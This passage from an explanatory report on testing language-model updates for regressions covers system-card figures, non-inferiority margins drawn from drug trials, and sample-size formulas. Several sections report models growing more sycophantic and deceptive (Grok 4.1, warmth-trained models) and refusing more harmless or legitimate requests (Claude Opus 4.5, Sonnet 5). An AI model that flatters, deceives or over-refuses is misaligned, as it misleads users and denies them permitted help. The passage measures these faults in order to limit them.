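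Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, separated noise from real change by asking each model 2,000 questions ten times each. He adapted an index that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really changed. The index is the change in a question's accuracy divided by the standard error of that change, and the change is considered reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below -1.96. Overall accuracy rose from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3, with accuracy reliably improving on 306 questions and reliably falling on 254.

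Cacioli reports that randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many as 254 deteriorations. However, a swap turns a real improvement into a deterioration, so this check measures the balance between gains and losses, not whether answers changed. The sizes of the changes are better evidence that answers changed. Among the questions that reliably changed, the median shift was nine correct answers out of ten.

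Single answers were a poor guide to these changes. In an update from Llama 3 to 3.1, a quarter of the 329 changes that appeared in single answers were not reliable under repeated sampling, and 42% of the reliable changes did not appear in single answers.

Changes to individual answers can add up to a regression in part of a benchmark. Both updates Cacioli studied improved overall results, but Llama got worse on more physics questions than it improved on, and so did Qwen on law questions. His statistical tests show that the pattern of change differed between subjects, but not that Llama truly got worse at physics or Qwen at law.

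A release test that compares rates doesn't count flips that cancel out. This is usually right, because the candidate harms no more users than the incumbent did. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that flips still burden users, who learn what a model can do for them and have to relearn it after each update. That is a reason for developers to report flips, but a rule against any flip would have blocked all of these updates.

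### Regressions in released models

Developers' system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing at launch, show many behaviors whose rates got worse after an update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) compares an update of ChatGPT's most-used model with its predecessor on deliberately difficult conversations. The table restates the card's scores as the percentage of responses that OpenAI's policies disallow.

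| Content | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 14.8 | 21.9 | +7.1 |
| Sexual content | 7.4 | 13.4 | +6.0 |
| Violent illicit behavior | 3.5 | 7.4 | +3.9 |
| Self-harm | 7.7 | 10.5 | +2.8 |
| Biology | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Extremism | 2.1 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Hate | 14.9 | 13.2 | −1.7 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 16.8 | 7.9 | −8.9 |

Four rates rose, three fell and one stayed at zero. OpenAI acknowledged regressions on sexual content and self-harm, and said that the other two increases, one of which is the largest in the table, had "low statistical significance". OpenAI doesn't report confidence intervals or the number of cases for these scores, so readers can't tell how large a regression is consistent with the data.

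OpenAI justified the release by saying that it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tested the model with users, and that ChatGPT has separate protections for sexual content. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed on self-harm. The launch announcement, *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), also describes better tone, relevance and conversational flow. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reports OpenAI's claim that the update reduced hallucinations by up to 26.8%.

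An average can hide a regression in one behavior. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, the model's overall score fell from 55.4% to 54.1%. On criteria set by physician consensus, it improved by 4.4 points at asking for missing information but fell by 10.1 points on part of emergency triage.

xAI's Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, had a larger regression on sycophancy. Its score rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the version that reasons before answering, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, and to 0.23 for the version that does not, according to Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please*. Both versions also ranked at the top of a test of emotional intelligence.

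The deception rate rose from 0.43 to 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, although xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company trained the model to be honest and that such training reduces deception. The test has 1,000 questions, so if each model's answers are treated as an independent sample, the rise to 0.49 is 2.7 standard errors and the rise to 0.46 is 1.3, which could easily be noise. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the company was using a language model to judge sycophancy and other harmful tendencies during training and lowering the reward for responses that showed them.

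Other cards describe smaller or more mixed changes:

- OpenAI reported "light regressions" for GPT-5.1 Thinking on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and said that it was working on improvements.
- Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, against 0.13% for Opus 4.1. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* quotes Anthropic's finding that this happened mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.
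- Claude Sonnet 5 had markedly less sycophancy and hallucination than Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic. It refused malicious cyber-related coding requests much more reliably, but it also refused more of the legitimate ones.
- GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A commentary on the system card, thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, argues that the earlier score was too high to come from a realistic test. GPT-5.2 Thinking had scored 97.1%, so part of the fall may be a return to normal.

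These examples show that companies release models with regressions of several points, often alongside substantial improvements. They don't prove that every update contains a regression. Developers choose which behaviors to measure and report, and a card that lists no regressions might reflect a narrow set of tests.

### Training for one trait can worsen another

Some regressions are side effects of an intended change. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute rewrote the responses in real conversations to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on these conversations, then tested them on factual and medical questions.

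Training models to be warmer raised their chance of giving a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness.

The warm models wrote shorter answers, but when Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for length, the effect fell only to 6.99 points. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates changed by between −13 and +3 points, so the training process alone probably did not cause the effect. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a system prompt asking for warmth produced similar but weaker and less consistent effects in two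 models.

Four of the five warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who checked only those measures would have missed the loss of accuracy. Conversely, the accuracy-first prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues tested reduced sycophancy but made models worse at acknowledging what users had shared.

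Such trade-offs make a regression somewhere more likely than if behaviors changed independently, but they are not universal. Echterhoff and colleagues further trained Llama 2 using Llama 1's predictions. On one test, this cut negative flips by 40% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%.

### What zero tolerance would mean

"No regressions" can mean any of three release rules. The table shows how often each rule would pass a candidate that is identical to the incumbent on ten behaviors with independent measurement errors.

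| Rule applied to all ten behaviors | Chance that an identical candidate passes |
|---|---|
| No observed rate is higher | 0.1% |
| No regression is significant at the 5% level | 60% |
| Non-inferior with Δ = 0 and α = 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |

Collecting more data doesn't help the identical candidate under any of these rules. With a margin of zero, the non-inferiority test requires showing that the candidate is better on every behavior, and a model that is exactly as good has only a 5% chance of passing each test. A larger test can distinguish a harmless candidate from a harmful one only if the margin is above zero.

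The significance rule puts the burden of proof back on those who suspect harm, although it looks the most workable. The usual remedy for its false alarms is to use a stricter significance level when there are more tests, which makes the rule even more permissive. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the share of harmful candidates released under such a rule rose from 92.7% with one measure to 99.7% with 32.

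Zero tolerance also gives developers a reason to use fewer measures. Under the significance rule, going from ten independent measures to twenty raises an unchanged model's chance of being blocked from 40% to 64%. If OpenAI had applied any of the three rules to GPT-5.3 Instant, it would probably have kept the older model, which gave more than twice as many disallowed responses about nonviolent crime. A developer can stop a regression like Grok 4.1's without zero tolerance. A margin of 0.05 on the sycophancy score would have blocked it regardless of sample size, because the observed increase was 0.12.

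The case for zero tolerance is strongest for a few severe behaviors, such as giving usable help with a biological weapon or encouraging someone to attempt suicide. One more failure could cause irreversible harm that no improvement in tone would justify. A nonzero margin would also require the developer to decide in advance how many more such failures are acceptable, which it may reasonably refuse to do.

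For these behaviors, the rule has to apply to individual responses, since a candidate can't be shown to improve on an incumbent whose failure rate is already zero. The developer can keep a fixed set of prompts, sample several responses to each, and block the release if people confirm even one severe failure. People need to confirm failures because a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 95% chance of flagging at least one harmless response in a set of 300. In OpenAI's biology results, three successive models produced no disallowed responses, which suggests that such a rule wouldn't have to block every release, although OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it tested.

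Zero tolerance requires a narrow definition of the behavior. The incumbent, GPT-5.2 Instant, failed 7.7% of OpenAI's difficult self-harm cases, so zero tolerance for every disallowed response about self-harm would have ruled out both it and the candidate. A developer could instead allow no responses that encourage suicide and set a nonzero margin for less serious failures.

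## How large a regression should be tolerated?

For most behaviors the margin has to be above zero, so someone has to choose a number. Drug regulators have the most developed method for doing this. They first work out the largest margin that could be statistically justified, then decide how large a loss, within that limit, is acceptable for patients.

### The two margins of a drug trial

When a trial compares a new drug with an existing one and has no placebo group, a margin that is too wide can let a useless drug pass. If the existing drug cures ten more patients in a hundred than a placebo, a new drug that cures ten fewer than the existing drug is no better than the placebo. The FDA therefore defines two margins. M1 is the whole effect that the existing drug, called the active control, is expected to have over placebo in the new trial. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that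 effect. It can never exceed M1 and is usually a fraction of it.

Investigators estimate M1 from earlier placebo-controlled trials, using the lower end of the 95% confidence interval rather than the middle. The draft guideline of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives an example in which that interval runs from 10 to 16. In the FDA's terms M1 is then 10. If the investigators choose a margin of 4, a drug that passes keeps at least

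(10 − 4) / 10 = 60%

of the existing drug's effect. This is the preserved fraction. If the true effect is 13, the middle of the interval, the fraction is 69%.

These figures assume that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones (the constancy assumption). If its effect has shrunk to 5, a margin of 4 preserves only 20% of it. If it has shrunk to 3, a drug with no effect is within the margin.

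The FDA used this method to evaluate reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials suggested that the existing drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1, which became M1. M2 was set at 1.05 points, based on the clinical judgment that a new drug should keep at least half of M1. The trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of that size, and the FDA approved reteplase.

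The "half" was not calculated, and the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI) objected to M2 on these grounds when the FDA published its draft guidance in 2010. EFSPI's *Comments on Draft FDA “Guidance for Industry”* predicted that companies would arrive at different values because they would consult different advisers, and asked how a drug that loses half the benefit could be called non-inferior. EFSPI wanted M1 to be enough. Pink Sheet's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that Pfizer, AstraZeneca and others also found M2 unclear and subjective, but the FDA kept its definition. The critics were right that M2 is a judgment, and model developers have even less to base it on because they usually have no M1.

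### Could a known-bad model replace the placebo?

The EMA distinguishes absolute efficacy, which means being better than no treatment, from relative efficacy, which means being worse than the comparator by no more than a clinically acceptable amount. Developers rarely need to prove that a new model is better than no model, so relative efficacy and non-inferior safety are closer to what they want to show. For both, the EMA expects the margin to be based on clinical consequences.

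A developer could still try to derive M1 from a model that everyone agrees is bad. Suppose a withdrawn version flatters users in 30% of test cases and the incumbent does so in 10%, with a 95% interval for the difference of 16 to 24 points. M1 would be the lower bound, 16 points, and preserving half of the incumbent's advantage would give a margin of 8 points. A candidate with a true rate of 17% would then be acceptable. This M1 would be more reliable than most in medicine, because the developer can run the bad model through the same test as the incumbent and the candidate, and so doesn't need the constancy assumption.

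But the margin then depends on how bad the bad model is. If the developer instead used a version that flattered in 60% of cases, with an interval of 46 to 54 points, the same rule would give a margin of 23 points, even though the incumbent, the candidate and the users were unchanged. The EMA makes the same objection in medicine, where a drug's large advantage over placebo doesn't make a large loss of efficacy acceptable. According to its draft, preserving a fraction of the effect helps to prove that a drug beats placebo, but does not by itself justify a margin clinically.

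A known-bad model is more useful for setting an upper limit on the margin. If a company withdrew a model because it was about 20 points worse, a margin of 20 points is indefensible. The right margin is presumably much smaller, but the comparison can't show how much smaller.

A developer without an M1 also has reason to apply its margin more strictly than the FDA does. The FDA may accept a drug that narrowly misses M2, for example by ruling out a loss of more than 52% of the effect instead of 50%, because meeting M1 still shows that the drug has some effect. The developer has no such second limit, so if it makes an exception for every near miss, the margin does little to limit regressions.

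### The European rules

The EMA's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (October 2025) would replace its *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* (2005). Public consultation on the draft ran from 13 November 2025 to 31 May 2026, and the agency's web page still listed it as a draft in August 2026. The two guidelines agree on most of what matters to a model developer.

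The margin should be based on the consequences of a regression of that size. The EMA asks investigators to explain which differences matter to patients, and to cite trials in which experts judged a difference of a given size relevant or irrelevant. Where evidence is sparse, it recommends consulting specialists or patient representatives. It expects the margin to be smaller than the smallest difference that patients would consider important.

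Investigators should also fix the margin before the trial, so that they can't choose one to fit the result. In Wu and Lim's agent experiment, the interval for Kimi K3 reached a loss of five points, and anyone who had seen it could have proposed a margin of six and declared non-inferiority.

A margin should not be widened merely because a narrower one would require a larger sample. The EMA wrote in 2005 that "a small study is not a justification for a wider non-inferiority margin". Its newer draft adds that, if no feasible trial could rule out a relevant difference, investigators should admit that they can't demonstrate non-inferiority. The FDA is more lenient and allows feasibility to influence M2. It notes that large cardiovascular trials seldom require a new drug to keep more than half of the old one's effect, because the trials would become too big. Model developers have a weaker case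 for this leniency, since they can usually generate another thousand responses more easily than a hospital can recruit another thousand patients. The main exceptions are behaviors that are rare or need human grading.

The EMA also forbids investigators to use a new drug's expected advantages to justify a wider margin. Investigators should test for those advantages, and if the trial confirms them, regulators can weigh them against a modest loss of efficacy. The FDA, by contrast, lists better tolerability among the reasons for choosing a wider M2.

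The history of dissolvable heart scaffolds supports the stricter rule. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* (Leening and Mahmoud, 2021) recounts that these alternatives to metal stents were meant to let patients stop taking anti-clotting drugs sooner. That expected benefit justified several non-inferiority trials, and the scaffolds passed them on early complications. Long-term follow-up then showed more late clots than with stents, so patients needed the drugs for longer, and the manufacturer stopped selling the scaffolds. A developer who accepts more sycophancy because they expect the next model to be better at coding takes a similar risk. Whether a proven gain in coding can compensate for more sycophancy is a separate decision.

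A drug can be both demonstrably worse and non-inferior, like the candidate in the earlier example with 5,000 test cases. In its 2005 guideline, the EMA concludes that investigators chose the wrong margin if they would find that result unacceptable. A developer can apply the same check before testing. A four-point margin for sycophancy is too wide if the developer would not release a candidate that had been proven to be three points worse.

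### Absolute and relative margins

Most of the margins so far have been absolute, stated in percentage points. A relative margin limits the ratio of the candidate's rate to the incumbent's. The table compares an absolute margin of two points with a relative margin of 25%.

| Incumbent's rate | Limit with a 2-point margin | Increase at that limit | Limit with a 25% margin | Extra cases per million at that limit |
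|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 1.1 times | 25% | 50,000 |
| 2% | 4% | 2 times | 2.5% | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 21 times | 0.125% | 250 |

The absolute margin always allows 20,000 extra cases per million. That may be a reasonable limit for a common, mild fault, but for a behavior that occurs once in a thousand cases, it lets the rate rise to 21 times its current level. The relative margin is much stricter for rare behaviors and looser for common ones. When the incumbent fails one time in five, the relative margin permits another 50,000 failures per million.

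Whether the margin is absolute or relative can change whether the candidate passes. In the example with 5,000 test cases per model, the observed rates were 10% and 12%, and the candidate passed with a four-point margin. The ratio of the rates is 1.2, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.34. On a base of 10%, a four-point margin is equivalent to a ratio of 1.4, so the candidate passes on that scale too. It fails with a relative margin of 25%, because the upper end of the interval is above 1.25.

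Relative margins have a practical advantage when the baseline varies between settings. The FDA found that death rates after heart attacks were falling as general care improved. A clot-dissolving drug that prevented a constant share of deaths would save fewer patients per hundred, so the 2.1-point M1 that the FDA had used for reteplase would be too large. The FDA used ratios for later drugs of this type. For example, the tenecteplase trial had to rule out an increase of 14% or more in the risk of death relative to an existing drug. The upper bound on the increase was 10.4%, and the FDA approved tenecteplase.

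Something similar happened when Pulipaka and colleagues tested models for sycophancy under two system prompts. The accuracy-first prompt shrank the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra from 37 points to about four, but Gemini's rate was roughly 2.4 times Astra's under both prompts. Ratios won't always be this stable. DeepSeek's rate of social sycophancy was 1.07 times ChatGPT's through the API and 0.74 times in the consumer interface, so neither the difference nor the ratio in one setting would have been a good guide to the other.

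An absolute margin allows a larger relative increase when the baseline turns out lower than expected. Leening and Mahmoud describe a trial of artificial heart valves whose investigators expected 30.8% of control patients to have complications and accepted an increase of 8.5 points, or 28% in relative terms. Only 9.6% of those patients had complications, so the same 8.5 points allowed a relative increase of 89%. Across the 59 trials in their review, investigators overestimated the control group's result for 62% of the outcomes with absolute margins.

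Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, calculated how often this could change a trial's conclusion. They converted each absolute margin to a ratio, using the event rate that the investigators had expected, and then applied the ratio to the rate they observed. In ABSORB Japan, a trial of a dissolvable scaffold, the expected rate was 9.0% and the margin 8.6 points:

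1. The highest acceptable rate was 9.0 + 8.6 = 17.6%, or 1.96 times the expected rate.
2. The control group's observed rate was 3.8%, and 1.96 times that is about 7.4%.
3. The rescaled margin is therefore 7.4 − 3.8 = 3.6 points.

The upper confidence bound was 3.95 points, so the scaffold passed with the original margin but failed with the rescaled one. Rescaling the margin changed the verdict in 11 of 48 comparisons, and 10 of those went from passing to failing. None of the 10 reports included a warning about this in its conclusions.

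These reversals show that investigators in many trials didn't tell readers that their conclusion depended on the choice of scale. They don't prove that the original verdicts were wrong. Greco and colleagues assume that the investigators cared about the ratio, but an extra complication harms a patient just as much when complications are rare.

Developers can avoid most of this problem by measuring the incumbent's rate before they set the margin, but they then need to revisit the margin when the incumbent changes. A margin of four points allows a rate of 20% to rise by a fifth, but if later releases bring the rate down to 5%, the same margin allows it to rise by four fifths. A developer can also set both an absolute and a relative margin and apply whichever is smaller. With the two margins in the table, the limit would be 2 points at a baseline of 20%, 0.5 points at 2%, and 0.025 points at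 0.1%, though the last would require a very large test.

### Reasons for choosing a number

The most direct way to justify a margin for a model is to count the people it would affect. The number of extra cases per day is

conversations per day × share in which the behavior could arise × regression.

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and users ask for feedback on their work in 2% of them. A regression of four percentage points would produce 80,000 more flattering responses a day. If the developer would accept at most 1,000 more, the margin would be 1,000 divided by 2 million, or 0.05 points.

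This calculation makes the stakes much clearer than "four points" does, but it only works if the regression on the test resembles the regression in real conversations, and benchmarks often consist of unusually difficult prompts. It also allows smaller services larger margins. A service with 100,000 conversations a day could accept the same 1,000 extra cases with a margin of 50 points, although each of its users would face a far greater risk. A limit on total harm therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the risk to each user.

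The margin should also depend on the severity of the failure. The FDA asks for a stricter M2 when a treatment failure is irreversible, and a developer could likewise allow four more mildly flattering responses per hundred but only a fraction of a point more that endorse a dangerous plan. It is easy to defend a stricter margin for the more severe failure, but hard to defend the exact numbers. If a model receives 10,000 questions a day about stopping prescribed medication, a one-point regression means 100 more responses a day that wrongly encourage the user to stop. If one user in 100 acts on such a response, the regression harms one person a day. If one in 10,000 does, it harms one person every 100 days. The acceptable margin differs a hundredfold between these cases, and a developer is unlikely to know which is closer to the truth. The EMA recommends linking margins to outcomes that matter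 to patients, but acknowledges that this is difficult when nobody knows how strongly two outcomes are related.

Even experienced investigators can choose margins that look out of proportion to the harm. Leening and Mahmoud found two trials of faster procedures for discharging patients with chest pain. One procedure shortened the stay in the emergency department by 3.3 hours, and the trial's margin allowed missed heart attacks to rise by 71%. The other procedure saved one hour, and its trial's margin allowed missed heart attacks to rise almost threefold.

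Users' inability to notice a regression is a fairly convincing reason to tolerate it in tone, but not in hallucination or sycophancy. If people who compare responses without knowing which model wrote them can't tell the candidate from the incumbent, a slight change in formality probably does little harm. But false statements do the most damage when users don't notice them, and users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that the company later withdrew. Individual users also can't easily detect a change in a rate. Someone who asks for feedback 50 times would expect five flattering responses from a model with a 10% rate and seven from one with a 14% rate. That difference could easily be luck, even when the service as a whole is producing tens of thousands more flattering responses.

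The weakest justification for a margin is past variation between releases. OpenAI published eight rates of disallowed content for GPT-5.3 Instant, and their average absolute difference from its predecessor's rates was 3.8 points. A developer who adopted 3.8 points as a margin would treat the size of earlier regressions as evidence that they were harmless. Some of that variation is also measurement error, so a developer with a noisier test would get a wider margin. The EMA's 2005 guideline rejects a similar argument, which justifies a margin by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, because the result shows how hard the difference is to detect but not whether it matters.

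Past releases can still help in two ways. Repeated runs of the incumbent show whether the test is precise enough for the margin. When Wu and Lim's two baseline runs differed by more than their margin, the appropriate response was to collect more data rather than widen the margin. Earlier releases can also serve as precedents if someone checked how they affected users. OpenAI attempted such a check for GPT-5.3 Instant with a user test that showed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. To use the 2.8-point rise on difficult prompts as a precedent, a developer would need to know how many conversations OpenAI examined and how large an increase it could have missed.

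The margin for most behaviors should depend on the number of people affected and the severity of the harm, because these are the only two of the four justifications that reflect how much damage a regression would do. Users' ability to notice a regression should set the margin only for matters of taste.

### Margins in recent AI research

AI researchers often use round numbers, such as Wu and Lim's two points. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) altered models' internal activations to change how the models use tools. It accepted a setting only if accuracy on legitimate tasks fell by at most five points, and used the same limit for every model.

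Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, did not choose a margin at all. He altered the internal computations of eight open-weight models and asked each model whether anything had changed. He scored the answers by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the result was about 0.5007. To show that any real ability was negligible, Ferrara needed an equivalence test, which normally requires a margin on either side of 0.5. He instead calculated the smallest margin with which the test would succeed:

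observed AUROC − 0.5 + z × standard error.

Ferrara's answer was less than 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points. Readers can compare this with whatever difference they consider important, so they don't have to rely on a threshold that Ferrara might have picked for convenience.

In a comparison of two models, the equivalent figure is the upper confidence bound on d. It was 3.2 points in the example with 5,000 test cases, so someone who could tolerate four more flattering responses per hundred would be satisfied, but someone who could tolerate only two would not. The bound is therefore worth publishing, but it can't serve as a release rule, because any candidate, even one that is 20 points worse, would pass with a large enough margin, and the developer would have to decide after seeing the result whether that margin was small enough. The EMA adds that drawing conclusions from the observed interval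 amounts to repeating the test with smaller and smaller margins, which can raise the risk of false positives when a trial also tests secondary outcomes. A developer can instead fix the margin in advance, base the release decision on it, and publish the upper bound for users whose tolerance is lower.

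## How many test cases are needed, especially for rare behaviors?

Halving the margin requires about four times as many test cases to show that a candidate is within it. For a rare behavior with a relative margin, the number can reach hundreds of thousands.

### The sample-size formula

A candidate passes the non-inferiority test when the observed d is below Δ − z_α × SE, where SE is the standard error of d and z_α is 1.96 for α = 2.5%. If the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, the observed d varies around zero. It falls below the threshold 90% of the time when the threshold is 1.28 standard errors above zero. With z_power for this second multiplier (0.84 for 80% power), the condition is

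Δ = (z_α + z_power) × SE.

For two independent samples of n cases each and a shared true rate p, the squared standard error is 2p(1 − p)/n. Solving for n gives

n = (z_α + z_power)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ² per model.

At α = 2.5% and 90% power, the first factor is about 10.5.

| Rate of both models | Margin | Cases per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 points | 1,200 |
| 5% | 1 point | 10,000 |
| 2% | 0.5 points (25% of the rate) | 16,500 |
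| 0.1% | 0.025 points (25% of the rate) | 336,000 |

By this formula, the flattery test with 500 cases per model was too small for its four-point margin. It would have passed an equally good candidate only 56% of the time.

The last two rows have the same relative margin, but the rarer behavior needs 20 times as many cases. In both, the developer has to observe about 330 failures from each model, which takes more cases when failures are rarer.

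If the candidate's true rate is worse than the incumbent's by d (negative if it is better), Δ − d replaces Δ in the formula. With a 5% rate and a one-point margin, a candidate that is half a point worse is within the margin, but the developer needs about 42,000 cases per model to have a 90% chance of passing it. For a candidate that is a full point better, 2,300 are enough. *Beyond Point Estimates* gives the same formula for clustered data and checks it by simulation. In one set-up, the formula gave 10,000 observations for 90% power, and the simulated power was 91.4%. However, the variance in the formula came from a simulated pilot of 200,000 observations, and few developers will have a pilot 20 times the size of the test.

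Overestimating the event rate can make the planned sample far too small. In one heart trial that Greco and colleagues reviewed, the investigators expected 18.8% of control patients to have an event, but only 5.9% did. Greco and colleagues calculated that keeping the same relative margin at the lower rate would have required 104,868 patients instead of 2,488.

### Pairing the models' answers

These numbers fall if both models answer the same prompts and the developer compares their answers prompt by prompt. In the flattery example, the incumbent flattered in 50 of 500 cases and the candidate in 60. The table shows one way those cases could overlap.

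| | Incumbent flatters | Incumbent does not |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flatters | 45 | 15 |
| Candidate does not | 5 | 435 |

The models disagree on 20 prompts. Statisticians call these discordant pairs, and they are the negative and positive flips described earlier. The difference is (15 − 5)/500, or +2 points, as before. If b and c are the two kinds of discordant pair, the paired standard error is

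√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or 0.9 points here, compared with 2.0 for independent samples. The 95% interval shrinks from (−1.9, +5.9) to (+0.3, +3.7). The candidate now passes with a four-point margin, and the same data also show that it is worse than the incumbent.

McNemar's test, the classic test for paired data, checks whether one model loses more of the discordant pairs than would be expected if each were a fair coin toss. It tests for any difference between the models, so it can't replace the non-inferiority test, which works as before but uses the paired standard error.

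To plan a paired test, the developer puts the expected share of discordant pairs in place of 2p(1 − p):

n = (z_α + z_power)² × discordant share / Δ².

Two models that each fail on 5% of prompts, with unrelated failures, would disagree on 9.5% of prompts, which gives the earlier figure of 10,000 prompts. If they disagree on only 4%, about 4,200 prompts are enough.

Pairing doesn't always save this much. On PIQA, Llama 1 and Llama 2 disagreed on 23% of questions. They would have disagreed on 38% if their failures were unrelated, so pairing would cut the required number of questions by about 39%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the saving depends on whether the same questions tend to be difficult for both models. If a rare failure is equally likely on every prompt, the incumbent's failures don't help predict the candidate's, and pairing saves nothing. *evalci* (2026),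 a Python library for comparing models, can simulate a test's power for different degrees of shared difficulty.

### Repeated samples and related prompts

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. If a test has 100 prompts with 100 responses to each, and a model always fails on five of the prompts and never on the others, the 10,000 responses contain no more information about prompts outside the test than one response per prompt would. The standard error of the model's failure rate is 2.2 percentage points, whereas the formula for 10,000 independent cases gives 0.2.

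Miller splits the variance of a model's average score into two parts:

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n,

where n is the number of questions and K the number of responses to each. Extra responses reduce only the second part. When difficulty varies evenly from 0 to 1, a second response to each question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one response to ten per model lowers the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior and can increase the variance between questions.

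Prompts from one template have a similar problem. If a candidate handles "review my poem" badly, it will probably handle "review my short story" badly too. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, in which a cluster is a group of related prompts:

1. Subtract the average difference from each prompt's difference between the models.
2. Add up the results within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total and add the squares.
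4. Take the square root and divide by the number of prompts.

The clustered standard error is large when prompts in a cluster deviate in the same direction, because their deviations add up. If the deviations are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one.

The correction for clustering can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one. Since the required sample grows with the square of the standard error, such a test needs about nine times as many questions as the ordinary formula gives. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

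Developers who ignore clustering will pass too many bad candidates. In simulations with strongly correlated clusters of 100 to 300 observations, *Beyond Point Estimates* found that ordinary 95% intervals often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time. Clustered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, though some fell to 91% or 92% with only 50 clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares clustered standard errors with mixed-effects models. Mixed-effects models can assume that observations are equally correlated within every cluster, so clustered standard errors are safer when some templates produce near-duplicates and others don't.

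A common approximation for planning is to multiply the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation between differences in the same cluster. With 20 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the number needed rises from 4,200 to about 12,200. Writing more templates is usually better than writing more variants of each.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies these ideas to small open models before and after fine-tuning. Two of its tests have 30 questions with six paraphrases each, and Kaplan treats each question as one independent unit. For each comparison, he reports the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. An equally good candidate would need a margin at least that large to have an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test.

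For self-interested behavior, this figure was about 3 points when the model rarely misbehaved and 6.5 to 11 points when it misbehaved more often. For 35 single questions from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. A developer who used those 35 questions with a four-point margin would reject most equally good candidates. A more consistent grader would hardly have helped, because grading noise made up only 2% to 16% of the variability.

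Kaplan also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half the true one, a candidate exactly at the margin passes 16% of the time instead of 2.5%.

### When there are few or no failures

The normal approximation is inaccurate when a test produces few failures. With a failure rate of 0.1% and an absolute margin of two percentage points, the sample-size formula gives 52 cases per model. A candidate with a true rate of 2.1%, right at the margin, has a 33% chance of producing no failures in 52 cases. Its estimated standard error is then zero, as in Wu and Lim's DeepSeek result, and it passes, so the false-pass rate is 33% instead of the 2.5% the developer intended.

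An exact interval, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this by using the exact probability of each count. Its upper limit is the true rate that would produce a count as low as the observed one, or lower, only 2.5% of the time. A score interval, such as Wilson's, keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate, so the interval still has width when the observed rate is zero. The table gives 95% intervals for 3,000 cases, in percent.

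| Failures | Normal | Exact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.01 to 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.29 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.61 | 0.18 to 0.61 |

A model with failure rate p has no failures in n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If a test finds no failures, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p that makes this probability 5%. It is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. No failures in 3,000 cases therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.1%. For a 97.5% bound, the 3 becomes 3.7.

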